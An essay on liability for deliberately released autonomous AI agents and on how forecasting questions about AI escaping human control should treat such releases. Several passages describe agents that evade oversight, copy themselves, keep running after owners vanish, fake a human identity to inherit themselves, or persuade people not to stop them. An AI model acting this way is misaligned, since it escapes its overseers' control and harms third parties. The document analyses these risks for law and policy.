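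Under **strict liability**, the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the releaser did something the law puts in a special category and that it caused the harm. Blasting with explosives and keeping a tiger are traditional examples. A court probably wouldn't put releasing an agent that posts about lighthouses in that category, though the case for including the release of one that breaks into networks is stronger.

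**Agency law.** An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee does in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. This rule does not currently cover AI agents, despite their name, because a legal agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else and under their control, and software can't agree to anything. The American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of the law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Even if courts did recognize an AI system as a legal agent, a releaser who had surrendered control could argue that the system was no longer acting under their control.

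Treating the software as an instrument is usually better for the claimant. The California committee describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, because a company is responsible for what is on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or a fixed page.

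### An unattended agent that defames someone

Suppose the lighthouse agent posts that Ruth, the treasurer of a maritime museum, stole $40,000 in donations. A prankster planted this false story in a reply to the agent. The hobbyist has not logged in for six months. Ruth loses her job and sues.

In the United States, she would have to show that the post made a false factual claim about her, that other people read it, that it harmed her, and that the hobbyist was at fault. If the agent had only called her a barnacle, she would probably lose, because that is an insult, not a factual claim.

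A claim based on intent would fail, since the hobbyist had never heard of her. Negligence is more promising, because the hobbyist let an agent publish statements about real people without checking them, and an approval step would have taken little effort. The hobbyist could answer that the agent had posted harmlessly for months and had written only about buildings. That answer would be much weaker if the instruction file told the agent to have strong opinions and never back down, as MJ Rathbun's did.

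If Ruth were a well-known politician, she would also have to prove that the hobbyist knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the chance that it was. An owner who never reads the agent's posts has no beliefs about whether they are true. Ruth's lawyers could argue that running the agent unattended was itself reckless, but courts usually look for serious doubts about the particular statement, so on this point an owner who never read the posts may be safer than one who did.

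This protection weakens once the owner knows that someone disputes the post. If Ruth sent a complaint and the hobbyist read it but left the post up for another month, she could point to a decision by someone who knew she disputed the story and could have deleted the post with one click.

A hobbyist who had destroyed the password couldn't delete the post, so it would be unfair to blame them for failing to. But Ruth could still argue that they were careless to destroy the only means of correcting the agent's mistakes. Giving up control shifts the blame to that earlier act and may increase it.

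She might also sue others. US law largely protects platforms from claims over what their users post, but it is less settled whether a model provider has the same protection for text its own model produced. Suppose a court puts her loss at $60,000 and assigns 70 percent of the fault to the hobbyist, 20 percent to the prankster and 10 percent to the provider. If each pays only their own share and the hobbyist has vanished, she can recover at most $18,000. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the full $60,000 from the provider, which would then have to pursue the others for their shares. When an agent's owner has disappeared, whether this rule applies may matter more to the victim than how the court divides the fault.

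### California's rule on the autonomy defence

The hobbyist might try Air Canada's argument and blame the agent. In California, *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) rules this out. The bill took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, and added *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Under that section, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

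The law applies to both the private releaser, who used the AI, and the model provider, who developed it. The law puts both verbs in the past tense, so it still appears to cover a releaser who abandoned the agent last year or can no longer log in.

The law does not by itself make anyone liable; claimants must still prove every part of their case. The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the defence that the bill would ban. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would also exclude evidence about what caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it. The final law expressly allows such evidence, along with evidence that other people were partly to blame.

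A hobbyist who can't plead that the agent acted alone can make a similar argument, that no reasonable person could have foreseen what it would do. This sounds more convincing the less predictable the agent is. The best reply is that the hobbyist knew the agent was unpredictable when they released it. They didn't need to foresee the specific lie about Ruth, only that an unsupervised agent writing about the world might sooner or later publish something false about somebody.

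### Product liability and the bills in Congress

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, by contrast, a claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume part of it. The directive counts software as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

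The directive mainly applies to companies, including model providers that supply their software commercially. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, and a hobbyist running an agent for fun is not putting a product on the market. The directive might apply to a releaser who set an agent up to earn money. Either way, Ruth would get little help from it, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a damaged reputation.

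In the United States, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have drafted the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. They released an outline on 19 November 2026, and the statement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes requirements for "frontier labs". Targeted News Service reported that they released a discussion draft on 2 December. The draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

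The clause is therefore aimed at model providers, not private releasers. How much it would add in cases of deliberate release depends on whose intentions count. If a releaser tells an agent to attack a hospital, the releaser intends the attack but the developer does not. If the developer's intentions count, the developer could have to pay for a lot of other people's misuse. If the releaser's intentions count, the clause would cover an agent like MJ Rathbun, assuming its operator's account is true, but not a competent ChaosGPT.

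Other proposals also focus on developers. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, has written a model bill for US states that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. They would also not have to prove "absence of human control", so a court would not need to decide whether anyone had lost control of the agent.

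A few proposals go further. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill published by the US Senate Judiciary Committee, defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system for their own "personal or commercial use", which would include the hobbyist. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by senators from both parties to make users as well as makers of advanced models civilly and criminally liable.

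| Law or proposal | Private releaser | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 (in force) | Yes | Yes |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Rarely, unless acting commercially | Yes, if it supplies the software commercially |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | No, unless also the developer | Yes |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Within the definition of a deployer | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill (model text) | No | Yes, for catastrophic harm |

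A releaser who retrains a model makes it harder to say who developed it. In a second model bill, on product liability, the Future of Life Institute treats the frontier developer as the manufacturer unless someone else "substantially and unforeseeably" alters the model. Andy Ayrey arguably altered Llama substantially when he retrained it, but a company that publishes weights can surely foresee that people will retrain them. The company might therefore remain responsible under the bill for versions of its model that it has never seen.

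### Agents whose owners have died or vanished

All of these rules need a defendant, and a releaser can die or disappear. A dead releaser's estate may be able to pay for a while, but not decades later if the agent is still running. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) is a design project about agents that carry out a dead person's wishes. Hu and Long ask who is responsible for such an agent when its author can no longer "consent, repent, or be held to account".

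Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, compare ownerless agents to feral animals. Their paper is speculative design, which invents objects from a possible future to provoke discussion, so it is not evidence that such agents are common. They imagine agents on a blockchain that become ownerless when the owner dies, loses the keys, or is an online collective whose members stop voting. Nothing on the blockchain marks the change. The agent goes on earning and spending, but nobody corrects it, and over the years it comes to do whatever keeps it funded.

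A feral animal no longer has an owner who is responsible for it, but it still has the abilities that people bred into it. Hu and Fangting stress that such animals do damage because they are good at surviving, not because they are defective. Free-ranging cats, for example, kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States. An ownerless agent that was good at making money could likewise do harm without malfunctioning.

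They take several rules from the law on animals and suggest how each might apply to agents:

- **Capture.** Wild animals are *ferae naturae*, which belong to nobody until someone catches them. Whoever took over an ownerless agent's keys might become its owner, and bounties could encourage people to try.
- **Abandonment.** Owners answer for domesticated animals, and the law punishes people who abandon them. A similar rule would keep a named person attached to every agent.
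- **Pest control.** States eradicate feral pigs. Where nobody can kill an agent, companies could refuse to deal with it.
- **Protection.** American law protects wild mustangs as part of the country's heritage, and some ownerless agents might also win defenders.

Hu and Fangting's centrepiece is a fictional technical standard, dated 20 February 2035, that requires every agent on the Ethereum blockchain to have a human owner and a designated heir. If no heir comes forward, verified humans vote on a new owner. Hu and Fangting then describe how the rule could be exploited. Thieves could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead, and the heir to a valuable agent would have a reason to have its owner killed. An agent could also hire people to create a false human identity and use it to inherit itself. Each fix requires another institution to check who is alive and who is human, and agents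 that ignore the standard escape it.

### Where the comparison with animals fails

Unlike a feral pig, which can live on acorns, an agent needs a model, a computer and usually an internet connection, all of which somebody supplies. A court can order a model provider to close an account, a hosting company to wipe a server, or a company such as Circle to freeze an agent's dollar-linked tokens. It can do this even if the company has done nothing wrong, as long as the company is able to act and is within the court's jurisdiction.

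Hu and Fangting would answer that their agents don't depend on any one company. These agents buy computing from decentralized networks and keep their keys in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. But this doesn't stop people from unplugging the machine, as TEE_HEE's makers could have done. The reply works only for an agent that can restart elsewhere, using a model that many suppliers offer. Such an agent would be close to the self-sovereign agent that Qu and colleagues describe, which did not exist when they wrote.

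Hu and Fangting concede part of the point. They expect control to move to websites that could delist an agent, token issuers that could freeze its money and data services that could refuse to serve it. They also name two differences that make agents a harder case than feral animals. A state can kill a feral animal as a last resort, but they believe nobody could kill an agent on a blockchain that no one can alter. And while animals go feral through a steady trickle of escapes, a single immortal agent would be enough to create the problem.

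The claim that nobody answers for harm done by feral animals also needs a qualification. If abandoning an animal is an offence, the person who did it is responsible for the abandonment, and a claimant could argue that later harm was a foreseeable result. The same argument applies to someone who deliberately throws away an agent's password. It is much weaker against someone who died, unless the law expected them to plan for their death.

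### Whether strict liability would deter art and research

Strict liability for releasers would mostly remove the need for these arguments about foresight, since the releaser would pay for any harm the agent caused. The objection is that it would deter people like the lighthouse hobbyist, who might lose their savings over one bad post despite taking every precaution, while a large company can insure itself or absorb the loss. The NTIA, a US government agency, has asked how liability rules can avoid "stifling bona fide research" and innovative uses of AI, and whether some researchers should have a safe harbour, which would protect them from liability if they follow certain rules.

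Supporters of strict liability can reply that someone bears the cost either way. If the lighthouse agent has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing a $50,000 loss, the expected loss is $100 a year. Without strict liability, a careful hobbyist passes that risk to strangers like Ruth, who never agreed to the experiment. A hobbyist who would give up the agent to avoid an expected loss of $100 a year may not value it very much.

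This reply works well for projects that mainly benefit their owners, but less well for art and research, which also benefit people who pay nothing for them. *Agents of Chaos* gave the public useful warnings about agents, but the researchers would have borne the whole cost of any lawsuit. Unless hobbyists can buy insurance, a single $50,000 judgment is also much worse for them than paying $100 a year for 500 years.

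A narrower rule would answer most of the objection. Releasers who kept a working off switch, capped the agent's spending and published an address for complaints would be liable only for negligence, while those who knowingly gave up the power to stop their agents would be strictly liable. The hobbyist and most researchers could easily stay in the first group. Artists who wanted an agent that nobody could stop would be putting other people's interests at greater risk, so it seems fair that they should pay for the damage it causes.

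Rules of this kind don't help a claimant who can't find the releaser, and a strict rule gives releasers more reason to stay anonymous, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. The Institute for Law & AI has warned Congress that existing law may penalize the wrong actors and leave victims uncompensated. Making the provider pay when the releaser can't be found would at least give the provider a reason to check who its customers are. A downloaded model may have no customer to check, and its publisher could avoid liability only by not releasing the weights.

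## Deliberate release in forecasting questions

The author of a forecasting question such as "Will an AI agent operate outside human control before 2028?" should decide in advance whether agents that people release on purpose count. The question has to resolve to yes or no, so without a rule, whoever resolves it will have to invent one after the event, when people already have money or reputations at stake. A court doesn't always face this problem, because it can make someone pay for an agent's damage without deciding whether anybody lost control of the agent.

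The prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket interpreted the same Super Bowl halftime show differently. On these markets, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the share price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. According to the law firm Steptoe, people traded more than $47.3 million on Kalshi and over $10 million on Polymarket on who would perform. Cardi B danced and mouthed the lyrics, but she had no microphone and didn't audibly sing. Polymarket decided that she had performed, while Kalshi read its rules more conservatively. Such disputes seem more likely over loss of control, because specialists still disagree about what it is, while most people can recognize a performance.

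### Releases in existing questions

Manifold, a prediction market where most bets use play money, has many questions about harmful AI. Four of them would treat a deliberate release in very different ways.

One question in Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* series includes deliberate releases. It is copied from *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet* on Metaculus, another forecasting site, and resolves yes if an AI system copies itself onto 50 or more devices before 2030. "Either an accident or an intentional release" can count. The copying must not rely on continued human control, so an agent that waited for its releaser's signal before each round would not qualify. At least ten of the devices must also have a different owner from the rest, so a releaser could not produce a yes using only their own computers.

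Manifold's question *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* excludes agents "deployed by a human with an intent to cause damage." Company insiders must have switched the agent on for a harmless purpose, and the damage must exceed $1 billion, bankrupt the company or halve its market value.

Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* treats harmful orders in nearly the opposite way. Its creator clarified that a disaster qualifies even if a human told the AI to cause it, as long as the human did so "without providing detailed planning or control".

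Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* is about an incident in 2026 that causes more than $100 million in damages, and does not mention release. Its description, which an AI wrote, counts a system that "evades human oversight" but excludes one "operating as designed (even if harmful)" and "misuse by humans". An agent whose releaser told it to evade oversight would meet this definition but also fall under both exclusions.

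ChaosGPT, Truth Terminal and MJ Rathbun would not have produced a yes on any of these questions, because none of them copied itself or did enough damage. The table supposes that each agent had spread widely enough or done enough damage, while its releaser behaved as in the real case:

| Question | ChaosGPT | Truth Terminal | MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Yes | No, if Ayrey approved each copy | Yes |
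| Damage to a major company | No | No, because a person approved the posts | Only if the company's own staff had started it |
| $1 billion or 100 lives | Yes | Probably not, since market swings are generally excluded | Yes |
| Loss of control, $100 million | Disputed | Probably not | Probably |

Forecasting questions need more careful wording when a user gives an agent an open-ended goal rather than a direct order. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* series also asks whether an AI system will scam someone out of at least $500. A user may tell the agent to make $1,000 "WHATEVER IT TAKES", but the scam "must be the AI's idea". Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* allows broad instructions, such as an instruction to improve security, but not an order to hack a particular system. These rules are clear enough when someone releases an agent to make money.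 They are less clear for ChaosGPT's goals, which named no computer to break into but could hardly be achieved legally.

Other authors have tried to avoid relying on the releaser's intentions. Manifold's *When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent?* depends instead on the intent of the newly invaded machine's user. This is much easier to establish, because the owner of an infected computer will usually say that the infection was unwanted. However, the question would miss an agent that rented its new machines with donated cryptocurrency, since the hosting companies would have agreed to the rental.

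Manifold's question *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* requires the AI to be the primary cause, and suggests thinking of this in terms of legal or moral fault. Under this wording, the person who released an agent could be considered the primary cause of its damage even if nobody could stop the agent. Manifold's question *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* excludes incidents whose operators knew the risks and ignored them. That rules out most reckless releases, but it could also rule out an accident at an AI company that launched a model despite warnings about it.

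### Three possible clauses

An author who wants to settle the matter could add one of these clauses to the question about agents outside human control:

- Exclusion: "An agent does not count if a person knowingly started it, or an earlier copy of it, on the open internet with an open-ended goal and little or no planned supervision."
- Failed shutdown: "A deliberately released agent counts only if its releaser, a company it depends on or a public authority tried in good faith to stop it, and it was still running seven days later."
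- Out of reach: "An agent counts if, for 30 days in a row, no identifiable person, company or authority could have stopped it, whatever its releaser intended."

The table applies them to the three real agents, to TEE_HEE, and to two hypothetical agents from earlier: the one whose password went into the sea and the one that copied itself to forty machines. TEE_HEE's makers gave up control of its accounts but could still shut it down.

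| Case | Exclusion | Failed shutdown | Out of reach | Evidence a resolver would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT | No | No | No | Records showing whose OpenAI account it used |
| Truth Terminal | No | No | No | A demonstration that Ayrey can shut it down |
| MJ Rathbun | No | No | No, though its operator was unknown for six days | The operator's messages and the machine's shutdown record |
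| TEE_HEE | No | No | No | Proof that its makers could reach the machine |
| Password in the sea, nobody has tried to stop the agent | No | No | Yes, if no company could stop it either | Proof that no second password exists, and answers from the host and model provider |
| Forty copies, programmer has tried and failed | No | Yes, after seven days | Yes, if the hosts and providers also could not stop them for 30 days | Dated stop commands, later activity by the copies, replies from hosting companies |

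The exclusion clause gives the same answer in every row, so it is simple to apply once everyone accepts that a release was deliberate. Its drawback is that the forty copies in the last row do not affect the answer. Borderline releases, such as that of the iLands agents, would also be difficult to classify.

The failed-shutdown clause requires a dated event, which is easier to verify than an ongoing condition. The seven days leave time for a second attempt and for calls to the hosting companies, so a mistyped command alone doesn't resolve the question. The clause would still count copies that a hosting company could have deleted but was never asked to.

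Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* comes close to this clause but does not require the shutdown attempt to fail. The question, which comes from a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, resolves yes if developers try to disable their own system after it has shown "power-seeking behaviors", such as taking control of a crypto wallet or taking steps to spread. The system must have cost at least $5 million to develop. The question would resolve yes even if the developer switched the system off within a minute, which is reasonable for a question about warning signs but not for one about loss of control. Attempts by a releaser or hosting company that did not develop the system do not count.

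The out-of-reach clause is the closest to what people usually fear and the hardest to prove. It includes the word "identifiable" because a resolver cannot rule out an unknown person with a copy of the password. But this wording also lets an owner make an agent count as "out of reach" just by staying anonymous. If MJ Rathbun's operator had kept quiet and left the agent running for a month, a resolver might have answered yes even though the operator could have switched it off at any time. GitHub could have closed the agent's account but not stopped the program.

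Evidence is also scarce when the agent has done no harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that aviation and health care have formal systems for reporting accidents and near misses. An agent that nobody can stop, but that only publishes harmless posts, is a kind of near miss, and nobody has a duty to report it.

### How much of the forecast is about releases

Whether a forecasting question counts deliberate releases can greatly change its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 2 percent chance that an agent gets beyond human control without anyone intending it, and an independent 10 percent chance of a deliberate release that meets the question's criteria. The chance that neither happens is 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882, so the probability is 11.8 percent for a question that counts both and 2 percent for one that counts only the unintended case.

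Of those 11.8 percentage points, 9.8 come from years with only a release, 1.8 from years with only an unintended event, and 0.2 from years with both. If safety research failed badly and the unintended risk doubled to 4 percent, the forecast would rise only to 13.6 percent. If the chance of a qualifying release doubled instead, the forecast would rise to 21.6 percent. The forecast is therefore mostly about whether somebody will deliberately release an AI system, although the question appears to be about whether AI companies can control their systems.

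Assuming independence makes little difference here. The total would be 12 percent if the two events never happened in the same year, and 10 percent if every unintended event fell in a year with a release.

The probability of a deliberate release could reach ten percent even if very few people would want to do it, because one person is enough. If 1,000 people could each release a qualifying agent, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one release that year would be about 9.5 percent. With 2,000 such people, it would be about 18 percent. The number of people who could do it depends largely on how capable the freely downloadable models are.

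The three clauses lead to very different forecasts for the same world. The next table assumes a 10 percent chance each year of a release that meets the out-of-reach clause, and that in three of ten such cases somebody documents a failed shutdown within the year. It also assumes that these chances stay constant.

| Clause | Chance of yes in one year | Chance of yes in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 2.0% | 9.6% |
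| Failed shutdown | 4.9% | 22.4% |
| Out of reach | 11.8% | 46.6% |

A policymaker cannot work out the risk of an accident from the combined forecast alone. If the forecast is 11.8 percent, the chance of an accident is about 7.2 percent if the chance of a deliberate release is 5 percent, but only 0.9 percent if the chance of a release is 11 percent. A disagreement of six percentage points about how likely hobbyists are to release an agent therefore changes the estimated risk of an accident eightfold.

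Real forecasts have the same problem. Traders have put the self-replication question at 82 percent, but this figure does not separate escapes from releases. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, how likely an AI-driven event is to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62 percent and the median superforecaster 70 percent. The events they most often said they expected were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. They mentioned deliberate human weaponization of AI less often. These explanations help, but a cyberattack could be ordered by a person, happen by accident or follow a release, so the survey doesn't show how much of the 62 percent comes from loss of control.

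### Causing a yes, or faking one

Unlike most people who bet on an earthquake, someone who bets on a released agent can help bring about the outcome by releasing one. At 11.8 cents a share, $1,000 buys shares that pay about $8,475 if the answer is yes. Leaving aside the cost of the server, a bettor with a server and a suitable agent would profit on average if the agent had more than an 11.8 percent chance of qualifying.

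In a small market, an order of that size would push up the price and reduce the profit, and play money would give traders little incentive to release an agent. A market as large as the one on the halftime show would be more dangerous. Other traders would also have to allow for the chance that someone was planning a release, so a yes would become more likely as people put more money into the question.

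People who bet on no have the opposite incentive. They might help shut an agent down, which would be welcome, but they might also pay someone to keep quiet about a failed attempt.

The bettor may be an AI agent. Terminator2, which describes itself as an autonomous agent with 12 positions on Manifold, wrote a question about whether any AI agent would earn a return of more than 10 percent by the end of 2026. It disclosed that it had "skin in the game" because its own trading could make the question resolve yes. This was harmless, since the question is meant to measure good trading. The same conflict of interest would be much worse in a question about agents escaping control.

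A dishonest releaser can also change how a question resolves without changing the agent. Under the exclusion clause, someone who had bet on yes could call a deliberate release an accident. Under the failed-shutdown clause, they could film themselves shutting down one copy while secretly running another. Under the out-of-reach clause, they would only have to stay anonymous. A releaser who fears a lawsuit instead has a reason to deny involvement or claim that the agent was always under control. Outsiders can see what an agent does more easily than they can tell who decided it, as with Truth Terminal's posts.

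The standard of proof matters as much as the clause. The question about damage to a major company uses the "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that a claim only has to be more likely than not, so Shambaugh's 75 percent estimate that MJ Rathbun acted without direction would be enough. It would not be enough for the scam question, where "it must be confirmed" that nobody told the agent to break the law. That question suggests using logs of the model's reasoning as evidence of intent, but the releaser usually holds those logs and can edit them or withhold the embarrassing parts.

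A bettor might also find it cheaper to influence how the market resolves than to influence the agent. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a member of Kalshi's staff decides how a market resolves. Polymarket settles disputes by a vote among holders of a crypto token. An Astral Codex Ten reader, passing on a friend's experience, complained that buying control of these votes costs far less than the sums at stake. This evidence is second-hand, but a disputed release with no clear records is the sort of case that would go to a vote.

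### Remedies and their costs

The best remedy for the mixed forecast is to ask a separate question for each cause. One question would use the exclusion clause to cover only unintended events, and the other would cover only deliberate releases. In the example above, readers would see separate forecasts of 2 percent and 10 percent instead of a combined 11.8 percent. A bettor who released an agent could affect only the second question, which could go to an expert survey instead of a market with large stakes.

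The drawback is that somebody has to establish the cause. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a language model to sort reported AI incidents by intent, and tags about half as intentional. This suggests that sorting by cause is practical on a large scale. But the most common type of system in its data makes deepfake videos, which people almost always make deliberately. A released agent whose owner gives a misleading account would be much harder to tag.

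The author must also choose a source that includes the events the question covers. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, lists 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. The list would suit the question on unintended events but would be useless for the question on releases, because it would not include an agent that did what its releaser wanted.

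Requiring proof of an attempted shutdown addresses a different worry, that a releaser could abandon a harmless agent and claim it had escaped. Someone would have to show that the agent kept running despite their efforts to stop it. An attempt would be harder to stage if an independent observer chose when to make it and asked the hosting companies for their own records. The requirement would cause delays. It would also exclude agents that nobody tries to stop, either because nobody has noticed them or because they have persuaded people to leave them alone. Both kinds could be more dangerous than an agent that fails to hide.

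A minimum level of harm filters out trivial cases. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute, counted more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June. The count included cases of systems lying or ignoring instructions. A question with a definition this broad and no minimum level of harm would resolve yes almost immediately. Even a serious incident may not be a lasting loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes how, in July, the company Hugging Face found an autonomous agent inside its infrastructure and contained it.

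The choice of minimum also affects which disasters count. The question about $1 billion or 100 lives counts each death as $10 million in damage, so an accident that killed 60 people and did no other damage would not qualify, but a $5 billion outage would. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey would count the 60 deaths but not the outage. Any such minimum also excludes an unstoppable agent that has not yet hurt anyone.

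A high harm threshold makes cheating harder and more clearly criminal, which should deter most bettors. But anyone still willing to cheat would have to cause at least that much harm to win, so a market on deliberate releases should not rely on a harm threshold alone. Its rules could also exclude agents released by anyone who held shares in the question, though this would work only if the resolver could identify the releaser.

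Some agents' origins will be unknown, so neither question about causes could resolve yes with much confidence. A question writer could add a third question with the out-of-reach clause, which would count these agents no matter who started them. The forecast for this question would again mix accidents with releases, but readers could compare it with the forecasts for the other two.
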